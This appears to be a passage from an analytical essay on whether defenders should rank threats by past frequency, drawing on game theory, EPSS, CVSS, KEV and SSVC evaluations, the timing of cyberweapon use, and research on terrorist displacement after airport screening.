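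1 + 6*q* = 20/7, which gives *q* = 13/42, or about 31%.

Above 31%, the frequency rule is worse. The mix can therefore be the better choice even if the attacker is probably stationary.

The 31% depends on the numbers in the example, especially on how often the stationary attacker hits target 2. If it does so 80% of the time instead of 90%, the frequency rule loses 2 instead of 1 and the crossover falls to 17%. If target 2 receives more than half but less than five-sevenths of the attacks, the mix is better even when the attacker is certain to be stationary, because the frequency rule ignores the greater harm at target 1.

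A larger model in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) gives a similar result. A government divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas, and spending more on an area makes an attack there less likely to succeed. A strategic attacker sees the allocation and attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest, while a non-strategic one attacks with fixed probabilities. Wrongly assuming that the attacker is fully strategic generally does less harm than wrongly assuming that the attacker is non-strategic, even when the chance of a non-strategic attacker is well above 50%. However, unlike most defenders, this government knows the non-strategic attacker's probabilities exactly and values each city just as the attacker does.

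A log can help a defender work out which kind of attacker is present if it also records which target was guarded at the time of each attack. Once the guard has settled on target 2, the stationary attacker still attacks that target nine times in ten, while the adaptive attacker never does. Five attacks in a row on unguarded targets would therefore be strong evidence of adaptation, since the stationary attacker would do this only once in 100,000 times. A frequency ranking uses only the number of attacks on each target, so it leaves out whether the target was guarded.

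### Randomized patrols in practice

Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) describe three systems based on game theory that security agencies have used to randomize their schedules. ARMOR has randomized road checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. IRIS began scheduling US Federal Air Marshals in 2009, and PROTECT began scheduling Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. PROTECT uses a model in which attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes make mistakes, so it doesn't depend on attackers being perfectly rational.

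By 2016 the Coast Guard was also using PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). Tambe told the outlet that the systems had been successful. Their continued use shows that agencies find them practical, but is weak evidence that they prevent attacks, because terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that years without one would be likely under almost any schedule.

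Software repair is harder to randomize than the placement of guards, because a patch stays installed and a company gains nothing by randomly leaving a dangerous flaw open. Randomization is better suited to work that a team repeats, such as manual code review, searches for intruders, and test attacks on its own systems. If that work always follows last month's counts, an attacker can predict which parts of the system nobody will examine.

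### Defenses that remove the evidence for themselves

An attack can be rare because nobody wants to carry it out, or because the defense against it works. Suppose the defender in the two-target game has always guarded target 1. After 100 rounds against the adaptive attacker, the log holds 100 attacks on target 2 and none on target 1. A new manager who ranks by frequency concludes that target 1 doesn't need a guard and moves the guard to target 2. The attacker then hits target 1 for the next 100 rounds, until the counts are equal and the guard returns. The defender loses 1,000 over those rounds, compared with 400 if the guard had stayed at target 1.

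The manager mistakes the attack rate with the defense in place for the rate without it. Only the rate without the defense shows what the defense is worth. A company can make the same mistake when it reviews an old email filter or access restriction that has not been linked to an incident for years.

How much a company can do about this depends on why the attacks have disappeared. If the filter blocks them and the log records only successful attacks, the company can start recording blocked attempts too. That won't help if attackers have stopped trying. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence has no role in risk assessment for accidents, because accidents aren't deliberate, but it matters a great deal in security.

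A decoy without the defense can sometimes show whether attackers would come back if the defense were removed. Honeypots do this for software flaws that many companies fixed long ago, but they mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet. An attacker who targets one company and studies it may never touch a honeypot.

### When an attacker saves a weapon for later

The attacker in the two-target game strikes every round, but some attackers do better by waiting. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success exceeds a threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, so the defender sees fewer attacks, but a larger share of them succeed.

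Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled how long it pays to wait when using a weapon may reveal it. Their attacker has a way into a rival's computers, perhaps through a zero-day, and decides each year whether to use it. The decision depends on three things:

- The *stakes* are what the attacker would gain by using the weapon this year. The attacker knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones.
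- *Stealth* (*S*) is the probability that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence* (*P*) is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.

The best policy is to set a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let *u* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The value of holding the weapon, *V*, is then

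*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*.

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the weapon, gains *G* and may be able to use it again. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *uG* / [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)].

In one of their worked cases, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. If the attacker waits for stakes of at least 3, then *u* is 4/6 and *G* is 4.5, so *V* = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. Using the weapon every year is worth 5.47, and waiting for a 6 is worth only 2.94, because the target will probably have fixed the flaw by then. The best threshold is 3, so the attacker does nothing in one year out of three.

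Persistence and stealth both make the weapon more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. An attacker whose weapon would probably stop working even if unused should use it at once. If the weapon lasts indefinitely when unused, but using it halves its chance of surviving the year, the best threshold in the same game rises to 4. Greater stealth lowers the threshold, because an attacker who is unlikely to lose the weapon by using it has little reason to save it.

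Waiting is much more attractive when the stakes are very high in rare years. Suppose the stakes are 1 in an ordinary year and 100 in a crisis, which comes once in 50 years on average. With persistence of 0.95 and stealth of 0.1, using the weapon every year is worth about 3.3, while saving it for a crisis is worth about 12.5. There is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without a crisis, in which case an attacker who waits leaves no entry in the defender's log. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate.

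Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four historical cases, and it fits three of them reasonably well. The exception, which was not a cyberattack, is China's decision in 2010 to cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Importing countries responded by investing in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again, and Axelrod and Iliev judge that it should have waited for a more important dispute. The comparison is a loose test, because they mostly inferred stealth and persistence from what had already happened, which lets the model fit many kinds of behavior. For example, to explain why Chinese hackers spied so openly when the stakes were moderate, they suggest that the hackers' tools had either low persistence or high stealth.

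When more people search for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find and report the flaw a secret weapon uses, and the weapon then stops working. This lowers the weapon's persistence, so the model predicts that its owner should use it sooner. In 2026, the surge in flaws found with AI may therefore lead attackers to use some attacks they had been withholding, which would then appear in the logs.

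### Attackers who reuse what works

Most criminals have little reason to save a weapon for later. If stolen credit cards are worth about the same every year, the stakes are constant, and according to Axelrod and Iliev the best policy is to start using the weapon as soon as possible and keep using it for as long as possible. Criminals may also differ from the attacker in the two-target game, who can see every defense and switch targets without penalty.

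Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied mass attackers, who try the same exploit on huge numbers of computers. Building a reliable exploit takes a lot of effort, but keeping it in use takes little. The number of vulnerable computers shrinks gradually as owners install patches, so the attacker keeps using the old exploit until its returns are low enough to justify building a new one. A second exploit for the same version of a program would add little because it would reach mostly the same computers. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will usually have just one exploit per software version and will wait at least 100 to 400 days before replacing it.

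They tested this with records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They paired earlier and later attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same flaw. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still did. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than a repeat only after about 800 days. The one clear exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The second flaw's exploit was almost a copy of the first's, so it took very little work to build.

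Mass attackers respond to the whole population of computers, so their choice of exploit stays the same when one company patches a flaw. Their behavior is close to stationary from that company's point of view, and defenders who rely on logs can use last year's counts as a reasonable guide to this year's attacks.

The evidence covers only attacks that Symantec's software recognized, and it doesn't identify the attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern could arise if very few people could write exploits, or if attackers had trouble buying the components they needed. They also exclude targeted attackers, who study a particular victim and may build an attack just for that victim.

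The 31% crossover assumes that both kinds of attacker do the same harm per hit. If the adaptive attacker does ten times as much harm per hit, the frequency rule becomes worse than the 5/7 mix once the chance of facing that attacker exceeds about 4%. Targeted attacks are a small fraction of the total, but that alone doesn't put most defenders below the crossover.

The effort needed to build a new attack may matter even more. In the model, an attacker who can build exploits with almost no effort has no reason to wait and could use a new one at any time. The Symantec data date from 2013 or earlier, when exploits took skilled people a long time to write. AI models that can write exploits reduce that effort. Rewording a jailbreak takes even less, so attackers on AI systems may have much less reason to keep using old methods. Researchers have tested this possibility by letting attackers adapt to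 AI defenses.

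## How well severity scores and exploit prediction have picked out exploited software flaws

Software flaws allow a fairly direct test of ranking rules, because defenders share one list of flaws and can check later which ones attackers exploited. A rule is measured by its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it selected for repair, and its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. If attackers exploit 100 flaws in a month, and a rule selected 200 flaws, including 40 of those 100, its coverage is 40% and its efficiency is 20%.

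A rule can reach full coverage by selecting every flaw, so coverage means little unless we also know the effort required, which is the share of all known flaws that the rule selects for repair.

### What severity scores and KEV lists record

An analyst produces a CVSS score by answering a fixed set of questions about a flaw. Some are about how hard an attack would be, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the machine or a user to click on something. Others are about the damage, such as whether the attacker could read data, alter it or shut the system down. A formula converts the answers into a base score.

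A flaw's CVSS base score stays the same when attackers start using the flaw. CVSS has optional adjustments for current threats and for the importance of the affected machine, but these vary over time and between organizations, so public databases usually give only the base score. CERT/CC (2022), a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that the group responsible for CVSS advises against ranking by base scores alone. Many companies still rank that way, so researchers use base scores as the standard of comparison.

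Base scores also produce many ties. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. A team that asked for the 20 flaws with the highest CVSS scores would have received 198, because of ties for 20th place.

CISA's KEV list has no scores. According to Mell and Spring, an exploited flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE identifier, matters to federal systems or critical infrastructure, and has a fix or workaround. Entries are usually permanent, whether attackers used the flaw once or use it every day.

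### How EPSS turns sensor alerts into a forecast

EPSS began as a 16-variable formula that fitted in a spreadsheet, and its developers later replaced the formula with a machine learning model. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version in detail.

The model learns from attack records supplied by four organizations with sensors around the world: Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. For each flaw and each day, the records show only whether any sensor detected an attempt to exploit it, not how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded. An attempt counts even if the target machine never had the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the CVE list.

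Most of these sensors compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns written to recognize particular attacks. CERT/CC estimated in 2022 that only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so signature-based sensors could not record exploitation of the other 90%. Security companies probably write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, so the sensors may miss less than the 10% suggests. Still, the often-quoted figure that attackers exploit about 5% of flaws depends partly on which flaws have signatures.

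The model then looks for features that distinguish the attacked flaws from the rest. The third version used 1,477 of them, including:

- whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw,
- words in the flaw's description, such as "remote attacker",
- the answers behind its CVSS score,
- the company that makes the affected product,
- how long ago the flaw became public,
- how often people have mentioned it on Twitter.

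The most influential single feature was the number of references in the flaw's CVE entry. The model combines the features through a long series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier trees.

EPSS can give a high score to a flaw that nobody has ever attacked if it resembles flaws that attackers have used, for example because it lets them run code remotely and someone has just published an exploit. It therefore estimates an attack rate above zero for some classes of flaw with no observed attacks.

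The EPSS developers chose to leave the sensors' record of earlier attacks on a flaw out of the model's features. In an EPSS document that Mell and Spring reproduce, the developers explain that they had tried including it. Past exploitation was such a strong signal that the model gave low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack, and EPSS "would become reactionary rather than predictive". The third version did, however, use a flaw's presence on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) as a feature. EPSS can still give a modest score to a flaw that attackers are known to be using, and the developers say that evidence of exploitation should override the score.

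An EPSS score of 0.9 means that at least one sensor somewhere will probably detect an attempt to exploit the flaw within 30 days. It is not the probability that a particular company will be attacked, so a company calculating expected loss still has to estimate how likely an attack is to reach its own machines and how much damage it would do.

### The test on attacks in December 2022

Jacobs and colleagues trained the third version on a year of records ending in October 2022. They scored every flaw as of December 1, then checked which ones the sensors detected attackers trying to exploit during the next 30 days. The table shows their results for several rules.

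| Rule | Effort (share of CVEs selected) | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | About 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3 | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| On CISA's KEV list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| In Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

For the same number of repairs, EPSS version 3 picked out well over twice as many exploited flaws as CVSS. Selecting every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher covered 82% of the exploited flaws but required about 110,000 repairs. EPSS reached the same coverage with fewer than 14,000.

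The KEV list's coverage was low partly because CISA limits the list to flaws that matter to the government and critical infrastructure. Its efficiency was 53.2%, meaning that the sensors detected attempts to exploit that share of its entries that month. The other entries weren't necessarily mistakes, because attackers might have exploited them earlier or in targeted attacks that the sensors missed.

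The test also favors EPSS in one respect. The attack records came from the same sensor networks as its training data, so attacks those networks missed did not count against EPSS.

Empirical Security, the company that now develops EPSS, reports that its predictions have improved further. On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The company says the measure rewards ranking exploited flaws above the others. This description is consistent with the measure used in the 2023 paper, which is roughly the average efficiency across all levels of coverage.

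Version 3 scored 0.779 on that measure in 2022, but the two results aren't comparable. Sensors detected attacks on about 4% of all flaws in December 2022, and a higher share of attacked flaws makes a high score easier to get. The attack records also changed when version 4 added records of malware and attacks detected on individual computers, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

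### Repeat attacks and first attacks

The 2023 paper compared EPSS with six simple rules but did not test the simplest frequency rule, which is to repair every flaw on which the sensors have already detected an attack. The paper's totals suggest that this rule would have done very well. The sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 and on 12,243 flaws in the whole six and a half years, so an average of only about 157 flaws a month were new to the record. If December was typical, about 98% of the flaws attacked that month had been attacked before.

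Repairing all of the roughly 12,000 flaws with a recorded attack would therefore have covered nearly all the exploited flaws, with an efficiency of about 65%. EPSS covered 82% with slightly more effort. The estimate for the repair rule is rough, because some of the sensor networks did not supply data for the whole period. Few companies could have applied the rule, since the sensor data are proprietary. But the result agrees with Allodi and colleagues' finding that mass attackers keep using the same exploits for years. Mell and Spring cite a similar finding from the EPSS developers that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old.

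If only about 2% of the attacked flaws were new to the record, as estimated, EPSS could have missed all of them and still covered up to 98%. Its 90.4% coverage is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts the first attack on a flaw, which is where a forecast could most improve on a log of past attacks.

### Low scores before a flaw joins the KEV list

Koscinski and colleagues came closer to testing whether EPSS predicts first attacks. They looked up the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's KEV list at the start of every month from May 2021 to December 2024, and discarded scores from after CISA had listed the flaw. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had ever scored 0.5 or higher before listing, and 275 (22.4%) had no earlier score. They concluded that EPSS "may not be a reliable predictor" of exploitation.

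The 19.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.5 is a very high threshold for an event this rare. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a score of 0.1, and attackers exploit 100 of them during the next month. The scores were exactly right, even though every exploited flaw scored below 0.5. Those 1,000 flaws also deserved attention, since a random flaw has only about a 2.5% chance of a recorded attack. In the December 2022 test, a score of 0.088 was enough to put a flaw in the top 7.3% of the whole CVE list. The blog post *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives a more recent example, a flaw in a Rockwell product that scored 9.5%, higher than 95% of all flaws.

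The KEV list already had 866 entries at the end of 2022, a few months before version 3 of EPSS came out. About 70% of the flaws that Koscinski and colleagues examined therefore had scores only from the first two versions before they were listed, and those versions were much less accurate.

Monthly sampling probably accounts for some of the missing scores. If a flaw became public on the 5th of a month and CISA listed it on the 25th, the study would have no earlier score for it, even if EPSS had been scoring it for weeks. Other flaws were zero-days. EPSS can't score a flaw until it has a CVE identifier, and a zero-day usually gets one only after someone has discovered the attacks, so better modeling would not help with these flaws.

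Koscinski and colleagues also found that CVSS gave higher scores than EPSS to flaws that attackers exploited. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 were on the KEV list, and 12 of these had CVSS scores of 7 or higher. EPSS gave nine of them scores below 0.1 and had no score for three. But the top three bands of CVSS scores contained more than half of the 600 flaws, so a team that relied on them would also have repaired hundreds of flaws that were not on the list.

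These objections weaken the study's conclusion, but the problem remains. In the December 2022 test, 67.8% of the flaws with recorded attacks had EPSS scores of 0.36 or higher. Far fewer of the KEV flaws had reached a similar level before CISA listed them. This suggests that EPSS is better at predicting continued mass attacks than the exploitation that first puts a flaw on the list.

The type of attack probably also matters. 蔡小靚 notes that EPSS gave a flaw in Juniper network equipment only 1.7%, although CISA had listed it as exploited. An attacker needs local access to use the flaw, and it has appeared in only a few targeted attacks, so internet sensors would rarely detect it. In 2022, CERT/CC noticed that EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. It advised against relying on EPSS to protect the industrial equipment that runs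 factories, hospitals and power grids.

### Estimating which flaws attackers have already exploited

Mell and Spring proposed a way to use EPSS scores to look backward. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), estimates the probability that someone has already observed an attack on a flaw. The calculation divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day periods and takes the score at the start of each. If the scores are *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₖ, the probability that no period included an observed attack is the product of (1 − *e*) over all the periods. LEV is the remainder:

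LEV = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₖ).

If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion.

Small probabilities add up quickly in this formula. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites. Its EPSS score was at most 0.16 at the start of each of 20 periods, but its LEV was 0.70.

Mell and Spring also proposed a composite score for ranking repairs, which is the largest of three numbers: the flaw's current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a KEV list or 0 if it isn't. Every flaw on the KEV list therefore goes to the top. The SupportCandy flaw had a current EPSS score of about 0.08, so unless it was on the KEV list, its composite score would be its LEV of 0.70. The composite mixes the chance of a past attack with the chance of a future one, and Mell and Spring acknowledge that using it means changing the goal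 to include flaws that attackers have already exploited. This makes it closer to a frequency ranking than EPSS alone, although a flaw can still rank high without any confirmed attack.

Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound. They reason that a past attack makes another more likely, and that because EPSS mostly ignores past attacks, its scores are too low for flaws that have already been attacked. But LEV's formula needs the chance of an attack on a flaw that has not yet been attacked, and by the same reasoning, EPSS scores are too high for those flaws.

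Suppose 1,000 similar flaws each have a score of 0.05, and attackers exploit the same 50 of them every month, so the scores are correct every month. After 24 months, attackers have exploited only those 50 flaws, but the formula gives every flaw a LEV of 0.71, which implies that they have exploited about 708. The December 2022 figures show that real attacks are repetitive in this way. Mell and Spring list a mistaken assumption of independence among the possible sources of error, and they say the metric's margin of error is unknown.

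This matters for the other proposed use of LEV, estimating how complete a KEV list is. The sum of the LEV values for every flaw within the list's scope is an estimate of how many entries it should have. The result varies greatly with the flaws included. For the 66,125 flaws published since March 2023, when EPSS version 3 came out, the expected number of exploited flaws was 1,006, or 1.5%. For all 273,979 flaws, it was 39,925, or 14.6%. CISA's 1,228 entries would be about 3% of the larger number.

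That 3% is not a sound estimate of the list's coverage, and Mell and Spring do not present it as one. Many of the 39,925 flaws would fall outside CISA's remit, and the older EPSS scores are less reliable. The total is also more than three times the number of flaws on which EPSS sensors had detected attacks by the end of 2022, which was 12,243. New sensors and two more years of attacks might explain some of the gap, but repeated attacks on the same flaws probably explain some of it too.

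LEV is more informative for flaws that CISA has already listed. Mell and Spring found that selecting every flaw with a LEV of at least 0.1 would capture no more than 60% of the KEV list. A flaw's LEV can't be lower than any of the full-period EPSS scores used to calculate it. So for at least 40% of these confirmed cases, EPSS never reached 0.1 at the start of any full 30-day period, even after the flaw became public. Most of their analysis used EPSS version 3, so outdated scores are an unlikely explanation. The 40% figure is better evidence of a blind spot than the 19.9%, because it doesn't depend on a threshold of 0.5.

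### Decision trees that weigh exploitation against impact

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon introduced it in 2019 as an alternative to CVSS, and CISA later made its own version. As Koscinski and colleagues describe it, an analyst using CISA's tree answers four questions:

- *Exploitation*: Are attackers using the flaw, is there only a public demonstration of how to exploit it, or neither?
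- *Automation*: Can an attacker automate the early steps of the attack, up to the point of exploiting the flaw?
- *Technical impact*: Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- *Mission and well-being*: How much would an attack disrupt the organization's essential work or harm the public (low, medium or high)?

Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four instructions. "Act" means fixing the flaw as soon as possible, and "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual. "Track" and "Track*" both allow a fix on the normal schedule, but a flaw marked "Track*" may need closer monitoring.

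Exploitation is only one of the four inputs, so two organizations can treat the same exploited flaw differently. Koscinski and colleagues applied the decision tree to the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws at each level of mission impact. All 13 were rated "Act" at the high level, but at the low level eight were rated "Attend" and five only "Track".

At the medium level, the tree marked eight of the 600 flaws "Act", and all eight were on the KEV list. The analysts had used that list to decide which flaws attackers were exploiting, so the result shows that the tree can produce a short queue from evidence of exploitation, not that it can predict exploitation.

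SSVC can also use forecasts of exploitation. CERT/CC suggested that organizations whose networks resemble those behind the EPSS data could treat a high EPSS score as a reason to choose a more serious answer to SSVC's exploitation question. An analyst could then raise a flaw's priority before anyone had recorded an attack on it.

Three of the four criteria in CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies closely match SSVC questions. The fourth is whether the public can reach the machine. The directive gives agencies three days to make the most urgent repairs, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. Under the earlier rules, agencies usually had two weeks for KEV entries. The new directive also lets them defer lower-risk flaws. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, set a deadline of December 7,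 2026, for adopting matching rules.

### The dispute over triage in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic told defenders to prepare for about ten times as many reported flaws over the next two years, because AI models were becoming much better at finding them. It assumed that nobody could patch everything, so it advised patching flaws on the KEV list first and then those above an EPSS threshold. It also warned that AI models can work backward from a published patch to an exploit, and recommended patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

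A threshold based on the probability of exploitation has an advantage when published flaws increase faster than exploited ones. According to Empirical Security, repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher means repairing about half of all published flaws. That rule would have added around 50,000 repairs for flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November. A queue based on accurate EPSS scores should grow roughly in line with exploitation, which has risen much more slowly than publication.

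Michael Roytman, who helped create EPSS and co-founded Empirical Security, defended it in CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026). He compared EPSS to a weather forecast, which lets people decide when to take an umbrella instead of always carrying one. Ramy Houssaini, an executive at the internet security company Cloudflare, told CSO Online that CVSS and EPSS were both "fundamentally outdated". He argued that EPSS relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data" while AI has cut the time attackers need to minutes, and that companies should move to real-time defenses. Both men work for companies that sell what they recommend.

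Houssaini's description of EPSS is inaccurate, because the 30 days are the period it forecasts. Version 3 learned from a year of records, and the scores change daily. The data can lag in a more important way, because the model learns which features of flaws attracted past attackers, and published exploit code is one of the strongest. If attackers can get an AI model to write an exploit within hours, the absence of published code may no longer indicate that a flaw is safe to leave. Empirical Security says version 3's accuracy declined slightly over two years, so the patterns do change, though apparently slowly before 2026. Jacobs and colleagues considered whether attackers might turn to flaws with low scores, but in 2023 they knew of no evidence of this.

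Defenders can reduce the lag by retraining the model more often and updating its scores faster, but this doesn't give the model local information. An article published by O'Reilly in defense of EPSS acknowledges that a global model has no information on whether a flaw is on a machine exposed to the internet or on an internal system that accepts input from a single account. It recommends that companies build their own models from records of their machines, defenses and past attacks. Roytman also noted that flaws in a company's own applications and settings usually have no CVE identifier and so receive no EPSS score.

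NIST's decision to analyze fewer flaws in detail could also affect EPSS. In version 3, 1,299 of the 1,477 features came from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, including the details of CVSS scores, the type of weakness and the product's vendor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organization that issued the CVE identifier has already supplied one, and no longer schedules work on the backlog of flaws published before March 2026, except for those on the KEV list.

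The effect on EPSS may be modest. Version 4 can take product details and severity scores from the CVE program when the database lacks them, and some of the most influential features in version 3 came from other sources. But when details are missing, the model has less information for estimating whether a flaw that has never been attacked resembles the ones attackers use. Flaws with recorded attacks are less likely to lack these details because NIST makes an exception for those on the KEV list.

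NIST received nearly a third more flaw submissions in early 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to MeriTalk. Attackers seem to have exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI has found so far, according to research by the security company VulnCheck reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Newly published flaws have had little time to attract attackers, and Mell and Spring's estimate for flaws less than two years old was only 1.5%, so the 1% figure doesn't show that flaws found by AI are unusually safe.

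Evidence on how quickly attackers act is less solid. CSO Online cites a projection from Zero Day Clock that the average time from a flaw's discovery to its exploitation would fall from 2.3 years in 2018 to one hour in 2026 and one minute by 2028. Part of such a decline could be an artifact. If the average groups flaws by year of discovery, the recent figures leave out flaws that attackers will take years to exploit, because those exploits haven't happened yet.

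A large fall in the time attackers take to exploit flaws would change which rankings are useful. A daily EPSS score can help a team prioritize flaws that attackers will take weeks to exploit, but it may arrive too late for one they exploit within an hour.

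## Cases of attackers switching methods or keeping attacks secret

In theory, attackers will drop a method once a defense blocks it and switch to the next best one. To test this, researchers need a defense with a known starting date and a record of the attacks it did not address. Both exist for airport metal detectors, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

### Metal detectors and the attacks that followed

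US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. According to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003), hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter before the screening began. They promptly fell by almost 11 a quarter and stayed down.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism (attacks involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter from the recent numbers of every kind. Their intervention analysis adds a variable that is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterward. The coefficient on that variable estimates how much the number of attacks changed when the policy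 began, beyond the change predicted from earlier counts.

They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage taking and assassinations. Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations per quarter, a net rise of about five attacks. But incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, so blocking one kind of attack can also reduce another.

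Similarly, after the US government fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets dropped from about eight a quarter to just over three. But terrorists assassinated more diplomats and military staff outside the protected buildings. Sandler considers these assassinations more harmful to society than the attacks the defenses prevented.

The estimates use 84 quarters of data, only 20 of which came before the detectors. Terrorism was also becoming more common. In the US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces, transnational attacks averaged 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and 399 a year over the next five years. Some of the additional kidnappings and assassinations might have happened anyway. The model allows for recent levels of terrorism, but it can't separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of anything else that changed in early 1973.

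Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven with at least moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy, five of which covered airport screening. On average, screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The net effect across all the findings combined was not statistically significant.

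The agreement among these five studies is weaker support than it appears, because Enders, Sandler or their co-author Cauley worked on four of them, and those four used versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents. Lum and colleagues call their averages illustrative only, because the findings overlap and the studies used different time periods. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, explains that the database behind this research relies on news reports, so it probably misses attacks that got little coverage.

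### Whether hijackers became kidnappers

A rise in kidnappings after hijackings fell doesn't prove that would-be hijackers turned to kidnapping. For *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Dugan, LaFree and Piquero assembled data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and analyzed the 828 from before 1986 in detail. They tested whether each new policy lengthened the time between attempts. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints did, but when they separated hijackers by motive, the policies significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings.

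Many hijackers in those years wanted a ransom or passage to Cuba, and those who wanted passage would have had little reason to turn to assassination. If they account for most of the fall in hijackings, then other people committed the additional kidnappings and assassinations, possibly for reasons unrelated to metal detectors. How much this undermines the displacement finding depends on how many of the hijackings in Enders and Sandler's data terrorists committed. The lack of a significant effect on terrorist hijackings could also mean that there were too few of them to detect one.

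Dugan and colleagues also describe a forecast by the economist William Landes. Using data up to 1972, he estimated that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 additional hijackings, mainly in the United States, between 1973 and 1976. The actual number was 11. An airline that ranked threats by frequency in 1976 would have used the 11, although the value of keeping the detectors depended on the 41 to 67. Landes could make this forecast because he had good records from before screening began. The manager of an old email filter may not have such records.

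Hijackers also copied one another's successes. According to research that Dugan and colleagues cite, each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States between 1968 and 1972 led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. A method can therefore become common within months of its first success, and a defense that makes early attempts fail may also prevent later ones.

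### Protection that spreads to other targets

Criminologists have found that after a protective measure is introduced, crime often falls even in places it did not cover. They call this effect a diffusion of benefits, and have long disputed the idea that blocking one crime merely produces another. Offenders may not know exactly where the protection ends, or may decide that the alternatives are too much trouble.

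Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, used the Global Terrorism Database, a separate record of attacks, to compare trends before and after each of three counterterrorism measures. In most cases, terrorists had not changed their weapons, targets or types of attack. A later analysis of the same database considered only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. This is a better test of switching because the detectors affected these groups most directly. The analysis found signs of both displacement and spillover benefits across other methods, targets and weapons.

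Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, asked whether the security measures that followed September 11, 2001, pushed terrorists toward American targets abroad. They found no rise in attacks on those targets and credited the new security with protecting targets inside and outside the country. Another possible explanation is the disruption of al-Qaida in Afghanistan at about the same time, to which Sandler (2003) attributed a small drop in global terrorism.

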